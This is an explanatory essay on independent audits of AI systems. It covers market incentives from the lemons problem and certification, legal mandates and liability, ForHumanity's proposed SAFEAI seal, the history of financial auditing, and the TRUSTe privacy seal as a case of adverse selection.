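# Independent audits of AI systems: market pressure and government regulation as routes to safety

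## How audits, markets and laws can make AI safer

In an independent audit of an AI system, an outside body with no stake in the result checks the system, or the company that built it, against set criteria. Other industries have long used such checks: accountants examine the books of listed companies, laboratories test electrical goods, and inspectors visit food factories. AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than any of these, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argued in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes how to close the gap.

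Those who want more audits disagree about how to get companies to undergo them. Some rely on market pressure, meaning the effect of buyers, investors, insurers and lenders on a company's profits. If a company gains customers by passing an audit and loses them by failing, it has a financial reason to make its product safe. ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria for AI, has proposed a seal called SAFEAI based on this reasoning. Others want a mandate, a legal duty to undergo an audit or to meet a standard. Economists studying used cars half a century ago worked out much of what divides the two camps.

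### What counts as an audit

Many people call any close look at an algorithm's fairness an audit. ForHumanity's *Taxonomy* criticises this because the word already has a settled and much stricter meaning in finance. Brundage and colleagues offer useful definitions. Verification means confirming whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation means measuring or describing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. An assessment is any activity that does either or both, so a hobbyist who tries out a chatbot and writes up its mistakes has assessed it. An audit is a narrower kind of assessment, in which a qualified party systematically examines a company's records, technology and claims and bases its conclusion on evidence, so that other people can rely on it.

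An audit also needs a standard, a set of written criteria for the auditor to apply. Without criteria that everyone can consult, nobody can say that a company failed. The *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications policy, defines an AI audit as an evaluation against transparent criteria.

Certification goes a step further than an audit. ANSI, which coordinates American standards, defines it as a third party's declaration that a product, person, process or management system has met specified requirements. Companies often display the result as a seal, which shows only that the requirements were met, though the audit report may contain many reservations. The seal is handy for buyers who would never read the report, but it omits most of what the auditor learned. It is also not a warranty. Under the international vocabulary for this work, which Gaia-X's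 *Attestation* page reproduces, a statement of conformity does not by itself give anyone a contractual or other legal guarantee.

Unlike all of these, regulation gets its force from a government, which makes rules and can punish those who break them. The government may check compliance with its own inspectors, order companies to hire private auditors, or wait for someone to sue. Regulation creates duties, while audits are a way of finding things out, and either can exist without the other.

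Every audit involves at least four parties: the audited company, the auditor, the body that writes the standard, and the people who rely on the result, such as buyers, insurers, investors and courts. NIST, the US government's standards institute, calls the supplier the first party and the purchaser the second, and requires the third party to have no interest in transactions between them. Most auditors do not fit this definition neatly. Under the client-pays model, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, so the auditor may have no stake in any particular sale but has a strong interest in being hired again the next year.

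The body that writes the standard deserves more attention than it gets, because even an honest auditor will certify a weak product if the standard is weak. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), technical committees of industry experts write the standards. Most of these experts work for the companies that will adopt them, as Hadfield and Clark (2023) point out in *Regulatory Markets*.

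Two audits against the same standard can deserve different degrees of trust, depending on how much the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on what the company chooses to provide. At the highest, the auditor could rule out deliberate deception, though the top two levels are not yet feasible. Financial auditors call the public's misunderstanding of such distinctions the expectations gap. Outsiders think a clean audit means there was no fraud, but the auditor promised much less than that.

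### The market for lemons

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) offered an explanation for why a car that has just left the showroom sells for much less than a new one. After some months of driving, the owner has a good idea whether the car is sound or a "lemon" (a bad car). Buyers cannot tell, so sound cars and lemons sell for the same price. That price is too low for owners of sound cars, who keep them. The cars still on sale are then worse on average. As buyers come to expect this, the price drops again and owners withdraw more of the better cars.

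The arithmetic is short. Say that a share *q* of the AI products on sale is unsafe and worth *L* to a buyer, while the rest are safe and worth a larger sum *H*. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average:

*qL* + (1 − *q*)*H*

If a safe product costs its maker more than this average, the maker stops selling it, even though buyers would have paid that cost if they could tell the product was safe. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), which explains the Nobel prize that Akerlof shared that year, uses the same algebra for goods in general. Economists call the result adverse selection, because the terms of the market attract the sellers whom buyers most want to avoid.

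In Akerlof's own example, the market disappears entirely, although every car in it would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner. The quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that. At any price *p* up to 2, only owners whose cars have a quality below *p* will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A buyer values a car of that quality at three quarters of *p*, so nobody buys, and nobody buys at higher prices either.

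*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies Akerlof's argument to AI. A company that pays for safety staff, adversarial testing and ethics boards cannot charge more for its product, because a rival that did none of this can make the same claims. Investors also struggle to tell such companies apart. In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners that the paper cites, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, while 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small and records opinions, but the gap fits Akerlof's prediction that people will be willing to pay for a quality they cannot see.

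Papakonstantinou and colleagues think disclosure backfires on a careful company. A developer that publishes its system's weaknesses gives rivals, regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers a list they can use against it, while a competitor that keeps quiet avoids that risk. The list also hasn't been independently checked.

Unlike the owner in the used-car story, who knows the car, AI developers often do not know how their systems will behave. Brundage and colleagues give developers' limited ability to foresee risks as a main reason for outside checks. An auditor of AI therefore has to discover things that neither the developer nor the buyer knew. This makes audits more valuable but also harder to do well, since the auditor has to understand the same system with less time and less access than the developer.

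### When certification pays

Akerlof listed several institutions that keep markets working when buyers can't easily judge quality: guarantees, brand names, restaurant chains, licences for doctors and lawyers, and diplomas. An honest safety certificate serves the same purpose. It lets buyers tell safe products from unsafe ones, so they no longer offer every company the same average price, and a company can earn back what it spent on safety.

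A company that thinks only of profit will seek the certificate when

*R* > *F* + *S*

where *R* is the extra profit that the certificate brings, *F* is the auditor's fee and *S* is the cost of the safety work needed to pass. *R* covers higher prices and new customers, and also cheaper insurance or credit. It is the difference between the company's profit with the certificate and its profit without, so it grows if buyers begin to shun products that lack one. *S* includes less obvious costs, such as a release that comes three months late.

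The same inequality shows why honest auditing matters so much. The Academy credits Michael Spence, who shared the 2001 prize, with the insight that a signal works only if it costs different senders sufficiently different amounts. Spence's example was education, which employers can read as a sign of ability if able people find it easier to acquire. With a safety certificate, the difference is in *S*, because a careful company has already done most of the work that a careless one would have to do before it could pass. If *R* is bigger than the careful company's costs and smaller than the careless company's, only the careful one applies, and buyers are right to trust the seal. If the auditor goes easy on everyone, *S* falls to nearly nothing for both companies and both pay the fee. The keenest applicant is then the company that most needs to look better than it is, which is the same adverse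 selection seen with cars.

Spence also described an outcome in which nobody sends the signal, because nobody expects it to carry information. New seals can get stuck in this outcome. Buyers ignore seals they have never heard of, so companies will not pay for them.

In a hypothetical example, a company sells an AI programming assistant to banks. A basic certificate would attest that the assistant does not delete or leak its users' files. With it, the company would win twenty more banks, each worth $90,000 a year in profit, and save $200,000 on insurance, so *R* is $2 million. The audit costs $300,000 and the safety work $1.2 million. The company comes out $500,000 ahead, so it gets certified without a law requiring it, and its customers are safer.

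Suppose the certifier also offers a stricter certificate that requires safeguards against criminals using the assistant to write software for attacking hospitals. These safeguards would cost the company another $1 million. They don't benefit the banks, so *R* doesn't change, and the company declines the stricter certificate.

The sums so far leave out the harm to hospitals and patients. Without the safeguards, there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that costs them $4 billion. The safeguards would halve that chance, reducing the expected harm from $40 million a year to $20 million.

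| Invented figures, $ million a year | Basic certificate | Stricter certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra profit (*R*) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Audit fee (*F*) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Safety work (*S*) | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Gain or loss to the company | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Expected harm to outsiders avoided | 0 | 20 |

The company's choice stays the same because the last line of the table is not part of the inequality, and it would stay the same if that line were ten times larger. The company could prevent an expected $20 million in harm to strangers for $1 million a year, but it has no financial reason to do so. Harm to people who neither sell nor buy a product is called third-party harm, or a negative externality in economics. Even a perfectly honest certificate does not prevent it, because the certificate only informs buyers, and the banks here could know everything about the hospitals and still not want to pay.

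Real companies are a little less indifferent than this one, because some buyers care about strangers and a catastrophe is bad for business. But a company that cuts corners bears only part of the financial risk, since much of the damage to reputation falls on its competitors. Brundage and colleagues mention the Three Mile Island nuclear accident as the kind of event that can set back a whole industry, including its safer companies.

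Market pressure has a fair chance of reducing harms to a developer's own customers. If an AI agent wipes a customer's files or leaks its data, that customer can take the next contract elsewhere. Market pressure has very little chance of preventing someone from using a model to mount a cyberattack or help build a biological weapon, because most of the victims have never had a contract with the developer.

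### What law can do, and where it is weak

Laws can make a company account for harm it would otherwise ignore. If courts would make the company in the example pay for attacks on hospitals, the safeguards would reduce its expected damages. It would choose the stricter certificate once that reduction exceeded $1 million a year (5% of the harm avoided). A guaranteed fine of more than $1 million a year for selling without the safeguards would have the same effect. But liability is limited by what a company can pay. A company with $100 million cannot pay for a $4 billion disaster, and halving a 1% annual chance of losing everything is worth only $500,000 a year to it, so it would still decline the stricter certificate.

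A mandate can also bind every developer, including those who would not apply for a voluntary seal. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, stress that a universal minimum keeps less careful competitors from undercutting responsible developers. They add that insurers cannot price AI risks until the law is clear about who is liable, so much of the market pressure depends on legislation. They also worry that an industry's voluntary scheme may weaken political support for binding rules while achieving little itself.

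The best-known weakness of law is that it is slow, which scholars call the pacing problem. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, but its duties for high-risk systems will begin only in December 2027 and August 2028, after a postponement reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026). Legislators have often hurried only after a disaster. Brundage and colleagues recall that the United States began requiring drug makers to obtain approval before sale only after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. But they also note that leaders of the young aviation industry themselves campaigned for the federal law of 1926, because they believed that air travel could not grow without safety standards.

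Governments also know less about the technology than the companies do. Hadfield and Clark give the example of human oversight of AI, which is easy to require in a statute, though it is harder to specify what should be overseen and when. They cite early evidence that people are more inclined to trust a faulty recommendation when the model is explained to them, so requiring explanations might make some errors worse. Companies can also find lawful ways to avoid the burden of even a well-informed rule, as employers did under New York City's law on hiring software.

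Governments know too little about AI systems partly because their budgets are limited. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. Its tests, and those of its much smaller American counterpart, have found problems that developers fixed before release. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that most states could hire and keep enough technical staff.

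Hadfield, a scholar of law and AI at Johns Hopkins University, and Freedman, who runs the advocacy group Fathom, sort these difficulties into a technical gap and a democratic gap, which Hadfield and Clark had earlier called deficits. The technical gap is the government's lack of the specialised, often proprietary knowledge it would need to turn "make AI safe" into workable requirements. The democratic gap is the public's lack of any say when companies decide, as they do every day, whose data to use and which risks to accept. More expertise does not close the democratic gap. When riverboat boilers were exploding in the 1830s, engineers at the private Franklin Institute could work out how to build safer ones because everyone already agreed that explosions were bad. Bias in AI, however, also raises the question of what counts as discrimination. A 2021 ISO report offers statistical measures of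 bias, but Hadfield and Clark object that outside AI, societies settle that question through legislation, judges and juries.

Hadfield and Freedman argue from the two gaps that the work should be divided between private bodies and government. Private bodies should devise and run the tests, since they have the knowledge and can change course quickly. Government should decide which outcomes the public will accept, bind every company to them, settle liability, and grant or withdraw the auditors' licences. Their model is American stockbroking, where a private body, FINRA, oversees thousands of firms under a federal agency's supervision. For AI they favour a form of regulatory market, in which governments set outcomes and companies buy oversight from competing licensed private regulators.

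Both have a stake in that conclusion, since Hadfield helped to invent regulatory markets and Fathom campaigns for them. The distinction is still useful, but the work does not divide so neatly. A government must be able to measure an outcome before it can set one. Hadfield and Clark suggest accident rates for self-driving cars, which officials can count, but the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic can't be measured with a yearly count. To write a target for that risk, an official would need much of the technical knowledge that the scheme leaves to the private side.

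### Four questions about any audit

Buyers will ask for audits that check for harms they could suffer, and insurers will ask for audits that check for harms they would have to pay for. Where neither group has anything to lose, either the law has to require an audit or the AI company has to choose one because it thinks that is right.

Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for business from the companies they examine may gradually start to approve systems without proper scrutiny. They want more research on paying auditors through insurers, regulators or a levy on the industry, but admit that there is still little evidence for any of these options.

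A company's willingness to pay for a certificate is a less reliable guide to whether the safety work was worth doing when more of the harm from problems the audit missed falls on outsiders.

A company that fails an audit may lose a contract, pay a fine, be banned from selling its product or face a lawsuit. An auditor who wrongly passes a product may or may not face consequences too. Hadfield and Clark note that credit-rating agencies, whose misjudgments contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, had legal protection from liability for their errors and no formal government oversight. For the audited company, the consequences depend largely on whether anyone else learns of the failure. If the company can keep the report private and hire a different auditor, the failure costs it only the fee for the first audit.

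## ForHumanity's proposal for a safety seal that raises profits

Ryan Carrier, who founded ForHumanity in 2016, proposed auditing companies' AI systems and letting those that passed print the SAFEAI logo on their packaging. If a company failed and did not fix its faults in time, the public would learn what was wrong. Carrier expected customers to reward companies that passed and avoid those whose faults were disclosed, making safety profitable even without a law. By 2023, however, ForHumanity was campaigning for compulsory audits.

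### Why Carrier relied on markets

Carrier came to AI from finance, where he had worked at the credit-rating agency Standard & Poor's and run a hedge fund that used AI to manage money. In *Auditing AI with Ryan Carrier*, an episode of the podcast Pondering AI, he said that people in finance think about everything in terms of risk, while the technology industry liked to "move fast and break things". He said he started ForHumanity because he was scared of the future this would bring for his two young sons.

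Carrier (2019) set out his plan in *Implementing Guidelines for Governance, Oversight of AI, and Automation*, a February 2019 post for a computing magazine. His theory, which he called simple, was that if responsible AI is profitable and dangerous AI is costly, humanity gets the best possible result. Much of the pressure was to come from consumers, whom he expected to look for the seal when choosing products. He asked his readers to buy from companies that had it.

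In the interview, Carrier named three things that change how companies behave: laws, lawsuits and customer demand. Companies break laws much as drivers ignore speed limits. Damages from lawsuits make a harmful product more expensive to sell. He considers customer demand the most robust of the three.

Carrier's main example of the limits of law is Meta, which paid Texas $1.4 billion over its use of biometric data. He is certain that obeying the law would have cost far less, perhaps closer to a hundredth of that sum, and he complains that people dismiss such penalties as a cost of doing business. He believes Meta never properly worked out what compliance would involve, but he concedes that it may have earned more from the data than it paid. If Meta miscalculated, an auditor could have shown it that complying was cheaper. But if breaking the law was profitable even after the penalty, a seal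 would have changed Meta's mind only if customers who cared about the seal were worth more than the profit from the data.

Carrier also objects that the law comes too late, since a fine doesn't undo the harm. He wants auditors to check a system as soon as a company starts to use it. His objection applies to fines and lawsuits but not to laws that require approval before sale, as American drug law does. A voluntary audit prevents harm only if the company chooses to have it before launch.

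Carrier gives several reasons why companies resist outside checks. Many people in Silicon Valley believe regulation stifles innovation. He sees no evidence for this, but he accepts that safety controls could delay a launch from February to May, a serious drawback if a rival launches in February and wins the customers. Some developers think their own red teams, the staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses, are enough. Carrier thinks this ignores human nature, because well-meaning people drop safety work when they get busy or the boss wants the product next week, but finish it when they know an outsider will check. He criticised Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for calling for independent audits when OpenAI had not had one.

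### From draft rule to logo

The 2019 design has rules in five areas: ethics, bias, privacy, trust and cybersecurity. ForHumanity would give each area its own staff, who would hold two-hour office hours every day and keep an online chat permanently open, so that anyone in the world could help write the rules, with or without technical knowledge. When the head of an area thought participants agreed on a rule, the head would put it to the whole community and record any dissent. The board of directors would then settle the list of rules each quarter.

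Every rule had to have a yes-or-no answer, which makes it more likely that two auditors will reach the same verdict. Carrier wanted to leave out anything an auditor couldn't settle that way, but he hoped to turn many grey areas into rules about disclosure. For instance, an auditor may struggle to decide whether a hiring program's definition of merit is fair, but can easily check whether the company has published it. However, a company could pass a disclosure rule by openly describing a bad practice.

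Since then, ForHumanity has made some rules stricter than others. Companies must satisfy any rule that contains the word "shall". According to ForHumanity's *Independent Audit of AI Systems*, a company can either follow a "should" rule or document that it has accepted the risk and why. ForHumanity does not allow partial certification, but two companies can hold the same certificate even if only one of them took the recommended precautions.

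Under ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023), the audited company defines which system the auditor will examine and what its boundaries are, as long as the description does not mislead the public. Auditors examine contracts, internal logs, procedure manuals and public statements, and for some rules they test the system itself. Much of the evidence therefore shows that the company followed a careful process, which makes a safe product more likely but is weaker evidence of safety than a record of how the product behaved.

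A company that falls short gets time to fix its faults, and under the 2019 design ForHumanity would publish the failure if the company didn't fix them. Carrier called publication crucial for protecting both the brand and the public, but it also gives companies that doubt they will pass a reason not to apply. While few products carry the seal, a company doesn't stand out for lacking it, whereas a public failure makes it look worse than its rivals. Publishing failures works much better when audits are mandatory.

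ForHumanity later softened this part of the design. Under *Infrastructure of Trust for AI* (Carrier, 2021), a guide to who does what in the system, local rules determine what the public learns about an audit, and some results may stay confidential. Under the 2023 manual, a company that fails receives a letter of non-compliance, and one that passes receives a certificate that lasts 12 months. The auditor can withdraw the certificate earlier after a data breach, fraud or action by a regulator.

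### The comparison with accounting

Carrier models his scheme on financial audit. By his account, the major accounting firms jointly formed the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) in 1973, which produced generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). Later the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, made GAAP compulsory for listed companies. He sees this as a private industry building a system so effective that the government adopted it, and thinks AI companies could do the same.

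In fact, the legal duty to have accounts audited came forty years before FASB. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies offering new securities to the public to supply accounts certified by an independent accountant. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and allowed it to demand audited annual reports from listed companies. GAAP is also older than FASB, which took over writing it from earlier private bodies. When FASB began work, its rules applied to audits that listed companies were already required to have.

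ForHumanity's publications are also inconsistent about what happened after 1973. *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, a 2021 paper by Falco, Shneiderman and eighteen others, including Carrier, put the SEC's mandate less than 18 months after GAAP. The 2023 manual dates the mandate to 1975. In the interview, Carrier described a period of voluntary adoption before the SEC began to require the annual reports known as 10-Ks, but companies had been filing those since the 1930s. Even on ForHumanity's dates, the voluntary period lasted only about two years.

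Carrier's 2021 guide contains more evidence that accountants set up FASB because they feared the government would take over standard-setting, rather than purely voluntarily. He quotes John Biegler, who sat on the committee that designed FASB and recalled that its members felt this was a "last chance" to keep standard-setting in private hands. Carrier himself calls FASB's creation "a form of self-preservation for their industry".

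The years before 1933 are a better precedent for Carrier's proposal. Many large American companies already hired auditors then, because lenders and investors wanted accounts they could rely on. But these lenders and investors were protecting their own money, and third parties harmed by an AI system have no such leverage over its developer. A market-led scheme for AI also has to persuade companies to buy audits, which FASB never had to do.

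Carrier acknowledges that auditing AI differs from auditing accounts. Much of what an accountant learned in the 1970s is still useful, but Carrier does not expect an AI auditor's expertise to last fifty years. Few people will master law, ethics and cybersecurity, so he expects auditing firms to use teams of specialists. Constant retraining and larger teams would make audits more expensive, and the seal would have to raise profits enough to cover the added cost.

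### Enron and the auditor's independence

Compulsory audits did not prevent the 2001 collapse of Enron, an American energy company that had manipulated its accounts to inflate its earnings. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and another $27 million for consulting, as ForHumanity recounted in a 2021 post for Communications of the ACM. Andersen's consultants advised Enron on moving risks and costs off its balance sheet, and its auditors then accepted the results. Carrier compares this to grading your own homework.

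Critics might ask why a voluntary audit would do better than the legally required one that failed so badly at Enron. ForHumanity replies that Enron was an extreme exception and that 99.99% of audits are ordinary. That figure is weak evidence, because an audit that misses a fraud also looks ordinary until someone else discovers it.

The rest of the reply is stronger. ForHumanity blames the failure on Andersen's lack of independence. Its own licences forbid a firm to advise and audit the same client within 12 months, and limit how often auditors and consultants can refer clients to each other. ForHumanity based its independence rule on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 in response to Enron and other scandals. The rule would have barred Andersen from earning $27 million in consulting fees while it was Enron's auditor. It would not have affected the $25 million audit fee,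 which was enough to give Andersen a reason to please Enron.

Besides separating auditing from consulting, Sarbanes-Oxley set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to register, inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies. Listed companies fund the board through a compulsory fee, so it does not depend on the goodwill of the firms it inspects. The Act also moved the choice of auditor from executives to a committee of independent directors, and it required the partner in charge of an audit to step aside after five years. It is looser than ForHumanity's licence in one respect, because it bans only a list of services rather than all other work for an audit client. A company's auditor can still sell it tax advice if the committee approves.

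ForHumanity can reproduce some of this by contract. For example, its manual gives it the right to inspect auditors' working papers. But a contract binds only those who sign it, and a charity has no power to fine an auditor or compel witnesses to testify. It is also unclear what consequences an auditor would face for wrongly certifying a product. Carrier's 2021 guide makes auditors liable for false certificates, while Falco and colleagues wrote in the same year that AI auditors were not yet legally liable and would mainly risk their reputations.

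### Who pays ForHumanity

Carrier's 2019 post contrasts ForHumanity with credit-rating agencies, which take money from the companies they rate. He argues that ForHumanity can act purely in the public interest because it "does not exist to profit from audit compliance". Yet he lists its sources of income as donations and licence fees paid by companies that have passed the audit. Companies that fail can't license the logo, so ForHumanity would earn more if more companies passed. Even without shareholders, a non-profit has staff to pay, and Carrier wrote that the fees would let ForHumanity continue and expand its work.

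Under the 2023 manual, ForHumanity writes the rules and separate firms carry out the audits. Under this client-pays model, the audited company hires and pays one of these firms, which owes ForHumanity a fee when it earns revenue from the scheme. The scheme has some safeguards. ForHumanity does not decide who passes, and it offers every licensee the same terms, so no large firm can bargain for special treatment. If a regulator has approved a set of criteria, only that regulator can change them.

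ForHumanity still earns more when there are more audits, which gives it an incentive to set a lenient standard, since that would attract more companies than a demanding one. The strength of this incentive depends on how much of its income comes from licences, and Carrier's post gives no figures. FASB had a similar problem while it relied partly on contributions from accounting firms and companies. Sarbanes-Oxley replaced those contributions with a compulsory levy on listed companies, but a voluntary scheme cannot impose such a levy.

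Other AI assessments have the same conflict. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticises a system in which safety claims still rest on developers' own tests or on outside testers the developers select. Researchers tested in Gujarat, India, how much an auditor's judgement changes when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays the auditor.

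### Insurers, courts and agencies in place of shoppers

Falco and colleagues proposed that insurers, courts and government agencies should enforce independent audits, dropping the idea that consumers would drive the scheme. The audits would chiefly cover systems that can kill people or do other serious damage, such as self-driving cars, medical devices and financial trading software. A developer would assess the risks before putting a system into use and show that it complied with local rules. The system would also keep records, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators could work out what went wrong in an accident.

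These records would be especially useful to insurers. Falco and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that crashes because a garage disturbed its sensors while repairing a flat tyre. Without a record of the car's behaviour and of everyone who worked on it, an insurer cannot tell who should pay. An insurer could therefore refuse to cover any unaudited system, and most companies would agree to audits because they depend on insurance.

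Courts could put pressure on companies that insurers did not. If judges came to regard an audit as part of reasonable care, a developer that skipped it would be more likely to lose a lawsuit after an accident. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car can sue its maker without having been a customer, so the 2021 proposal is better suited to third-party harm than a logo on a box. The proposal also depends much more on government, because it relies on courts and agencies.

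Agencies could apply the most pressure, because some can fine companies or shut them down. But Falco and colleagues preferred to start with incentives such as tax breaks while regulators learned about the risks. They had not tried the scheme and wrote that it would need testing. Several of them also had an interest in it. Carrier ran ForHumanity, Falco and Shneiderman were fellows there, and another author worked for the insurer Swiss Re.

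### What ForHumanity had built by 2026

ForHumanity had written more than 3,400 lines of audit criteria by 2021. Its *CORE AAA System Governance*, which describes the basic scheme on which all the others build, reports over 2,600 contributors. The schemes in ForHumanity's *Projects* cover the EU's AI Act, data-protection laws in countries including Britain and Brazil, children's online safety, disability access and cybersecurity. A working group on hiring software has defined 62 uses for such software, and ForHumanity (2026) ties the hiring criteria to the AI Act's list of high-risk systems.

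ForHumanity also trains auditors. Candidates take online courses, score at least 70% on the quizzes and then sit a supervised, closed-book exam. In July 2026 its certification page offered courses and certificates for individuals but did not give the number of certified auditors or mention a SAFEAI seal for products.

There is much less evidence of companies passing audits. ForHumanity reported in an early fundraising appeal that audits were beginning "in a test environment". Neither the list of projects nor the certification page names a company that has since passed, or gives the number of completed audits. Without such companies, nobody can compare profits before and after certification, so Carrier's central claim remains untested.

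The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, lets authorities approve certification schemes that companies can use to help show that they comply. Carrier said in the interview that ForHumanity had submitted a GDPR scheme for AI and was waiting for a decision. The European Data Protection Board's public register of approved schemes, *Certification Mechanisms and Data Protection Seals and Marks*, has no ForHumanity scheme on the last page of its June 2026 version. By August the register had grown to 17 entries. The first ten include schemes from the testing company TÜV Nord and the accounting firm BDO Austria, but none from ForHumanity.

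ForHumanity also hoped for approval in Britain, where the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had approved five schemes by February 2024 (ICO, 2024). In July 2026, the ICO register listed three schemes under names from A to H, none from ForHumanity.

ForHumanity's position on mandatory audits changed over the same years. Carrier's 2019 post treats a mandate as something that might follow market adoption of the audit. His 2021 guide supports making audits compulsory, and the 2023 manual openly advocates it. ForHumanity's current statement of principles, *Independent Audit of AI systems*, says that public trust depends on "regular, mandatory, independent audits".

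Where governments will not approve a set of rules, Carrier still wants the market to adopt it voluntarily. He reports that corporate buyers have begun to ask AI suppliers about bias, data protection and whether they can explain their models' decisions. Part of this demand probably comes from the law. A company that uses biased hiring software can face a discrimination claim, so it has a reason to pay more for audited software. Such a buyer values a certificate of legal compliance more than a general promise of safety, which may explain why ForHumanity now bases so many of its schemes on particular laws.

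Following local law also limits what the schemes can demand. ForHumanity supports gender equality, but its manual allows it to leave gender equality out of the criteria for a country that does not uphold it. Where legislators have not yet acted on a danger, ForHumanity has no statute to turn into audit rules. Its list of projects includes schemes for privacy, hiring and children's safety, but none devoted to stopping people from using AI to build weapons.

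## TRUSTe: what happened when websites could buy a privacy seal

From 1997 an American organisation called TRUSTe sold websites a seal to reassure visitors about their privacy. The arrangement resembled ForHumanity's later plan for SAFEAI. TRUSTe began as a non-profit, charged websites to join, and expected consumers to favour sites that displayed the seal. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

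### What TRUSTe certified and how it checked

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and the trade body CommerceNet founded TRUSTe. Edelman writes that the US consumer-protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was threatening to make rules, and that the reputable companies behind TRUSTe preferred private certification. In 1999 the FTC called privacy seals "a particularly promising development in self-regulation".

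To get the seal, a site had to write a privacy policy for TRUSTe to review, tell visitors what data it collected and why, give them some choice over its use, and take part in a complaints process. In *Trustmark Schemes Struggle to Protect Privacy*, Connolly (2008) objected that the standard did not limit how much data a site could collect, although TRUSTe advertised the standard as consistent with international guidelines that do set limits.

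TRUSTe originally planned three seals to show how a site handled personal data, but no site wanted to display an unflattering one, so it settled on a single seal. In 2008 its chief executive said that companies would not join if TRUSTe made them get every user's consent for any use of personal data. The companies that had to meet the standard also paid TRUSTe between $500 and $25,000, depending on their revenue.

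According to Edelman, TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. It also scanned some members' sites, signed up for their emails to see what arrived, and invited complaints. TRUSTe (2007) reported in a fact sheet that it ran 592 scans in the 2005 financial year, of which 294 ended in failure or probation. The most common problem, with 106 cases, was a faulty or misplaced link for verifying the seal. TRUSTe expelled one company that year, but acted against 3,018 violations of its own trademark. It lost income both when outsiders used the logo without paying and when it expelled a member.

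Complaints often failed because TRUSTe defined its task narrowly. In 1999 users discovered that RealNetworks, a member, was secretly recording what people listened to with its music software. TRUSTe declined to investigate because the software, rather than the website, had collected the data. TRUSTe's (2000) complaint procedure classed as frivolous any complaint with no basis in the member's licence agreement, so users could not use it to challenge practices the agreement did not cover.

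### Who gains most from a lax seal

A famous retailer gains little from a seal because its customers already trust it, while an unknown shop gains more, whether or not it is honest. An honest shop can eventually build its own reputation, but a dishonest one has to keep winning over strangers, so the seal stays valuable to it for longer.

If the certifier mostly takes applicants at their word, both shops get the seal, and the certifier has little reason to look harder. In his 2006 blog post *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman pointed out that a certifier earns a fee for each certificate it issues and nothing for turning an applicant away. Tougher rules would also discourage renewals. A lax certifier risks its reputation, but that damage comes years after the fee.

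This is the lemons problem again, except that the seal meant to solve it now attracts untrustworthy websites. If visitors understood this, they would ignore the seal and websites would stop paying for it, but Edelman suggests that many visitors learn slowly or never. TRUSTe's early members included well-known companies, and more dubious sites could later profit from the trust those companies had earned.

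### Half a million websites compared

To test the theory, Edelman judged websites' behavior by ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software entered a different email address in each form it found and counted the messages that came back. It also took the programs that sites offered, installed them on virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman applied these ratings to about half a million of the most popular sites, from a list by a large American internet provider. He then compared members and non-members of two schemes, TRUSTe and the stricter BBBOnLine, which belonged to the Better Business Bureaus, a network that handles consumer complaints.

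| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Edelman uses Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, to work out when a seal ought to increase a visitor's trust:

*P*(seal | trustworthy) > *P*(seal | untrustworthy)

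A privacy seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. But about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal.

The result persisted when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and for whether its address ended in .com or .org. He also considered whether TRUSTe's members ran more complicated sites, since a site with email forms and downloads can fail tests that don't apply to a plain page. When he compared only sites with forms or downloads, the coefficient for TRUSTe's seal was about half as large as without controls, but still statistically significant. The type of site whose owner wants a privacy seal therefore probably explains some, but not all, of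 the gap in the table.

The BBBOnLine figures are less conclusive. Three of its 287 members were untrustworthy, compared with about seven if they had been like other sites, but none of Edelman's regressions shows a significant difference. Still, the figures give no clear sign that BBBOnLine attracted bad sites as TRUSTe did. Its applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and meet about three dozen rules. This took time, and a backlog built up. BBBOnLine closed its privacy seal in July 2008, apparently because too few sites had joined, while TRUSTe had more than 2,000 members.

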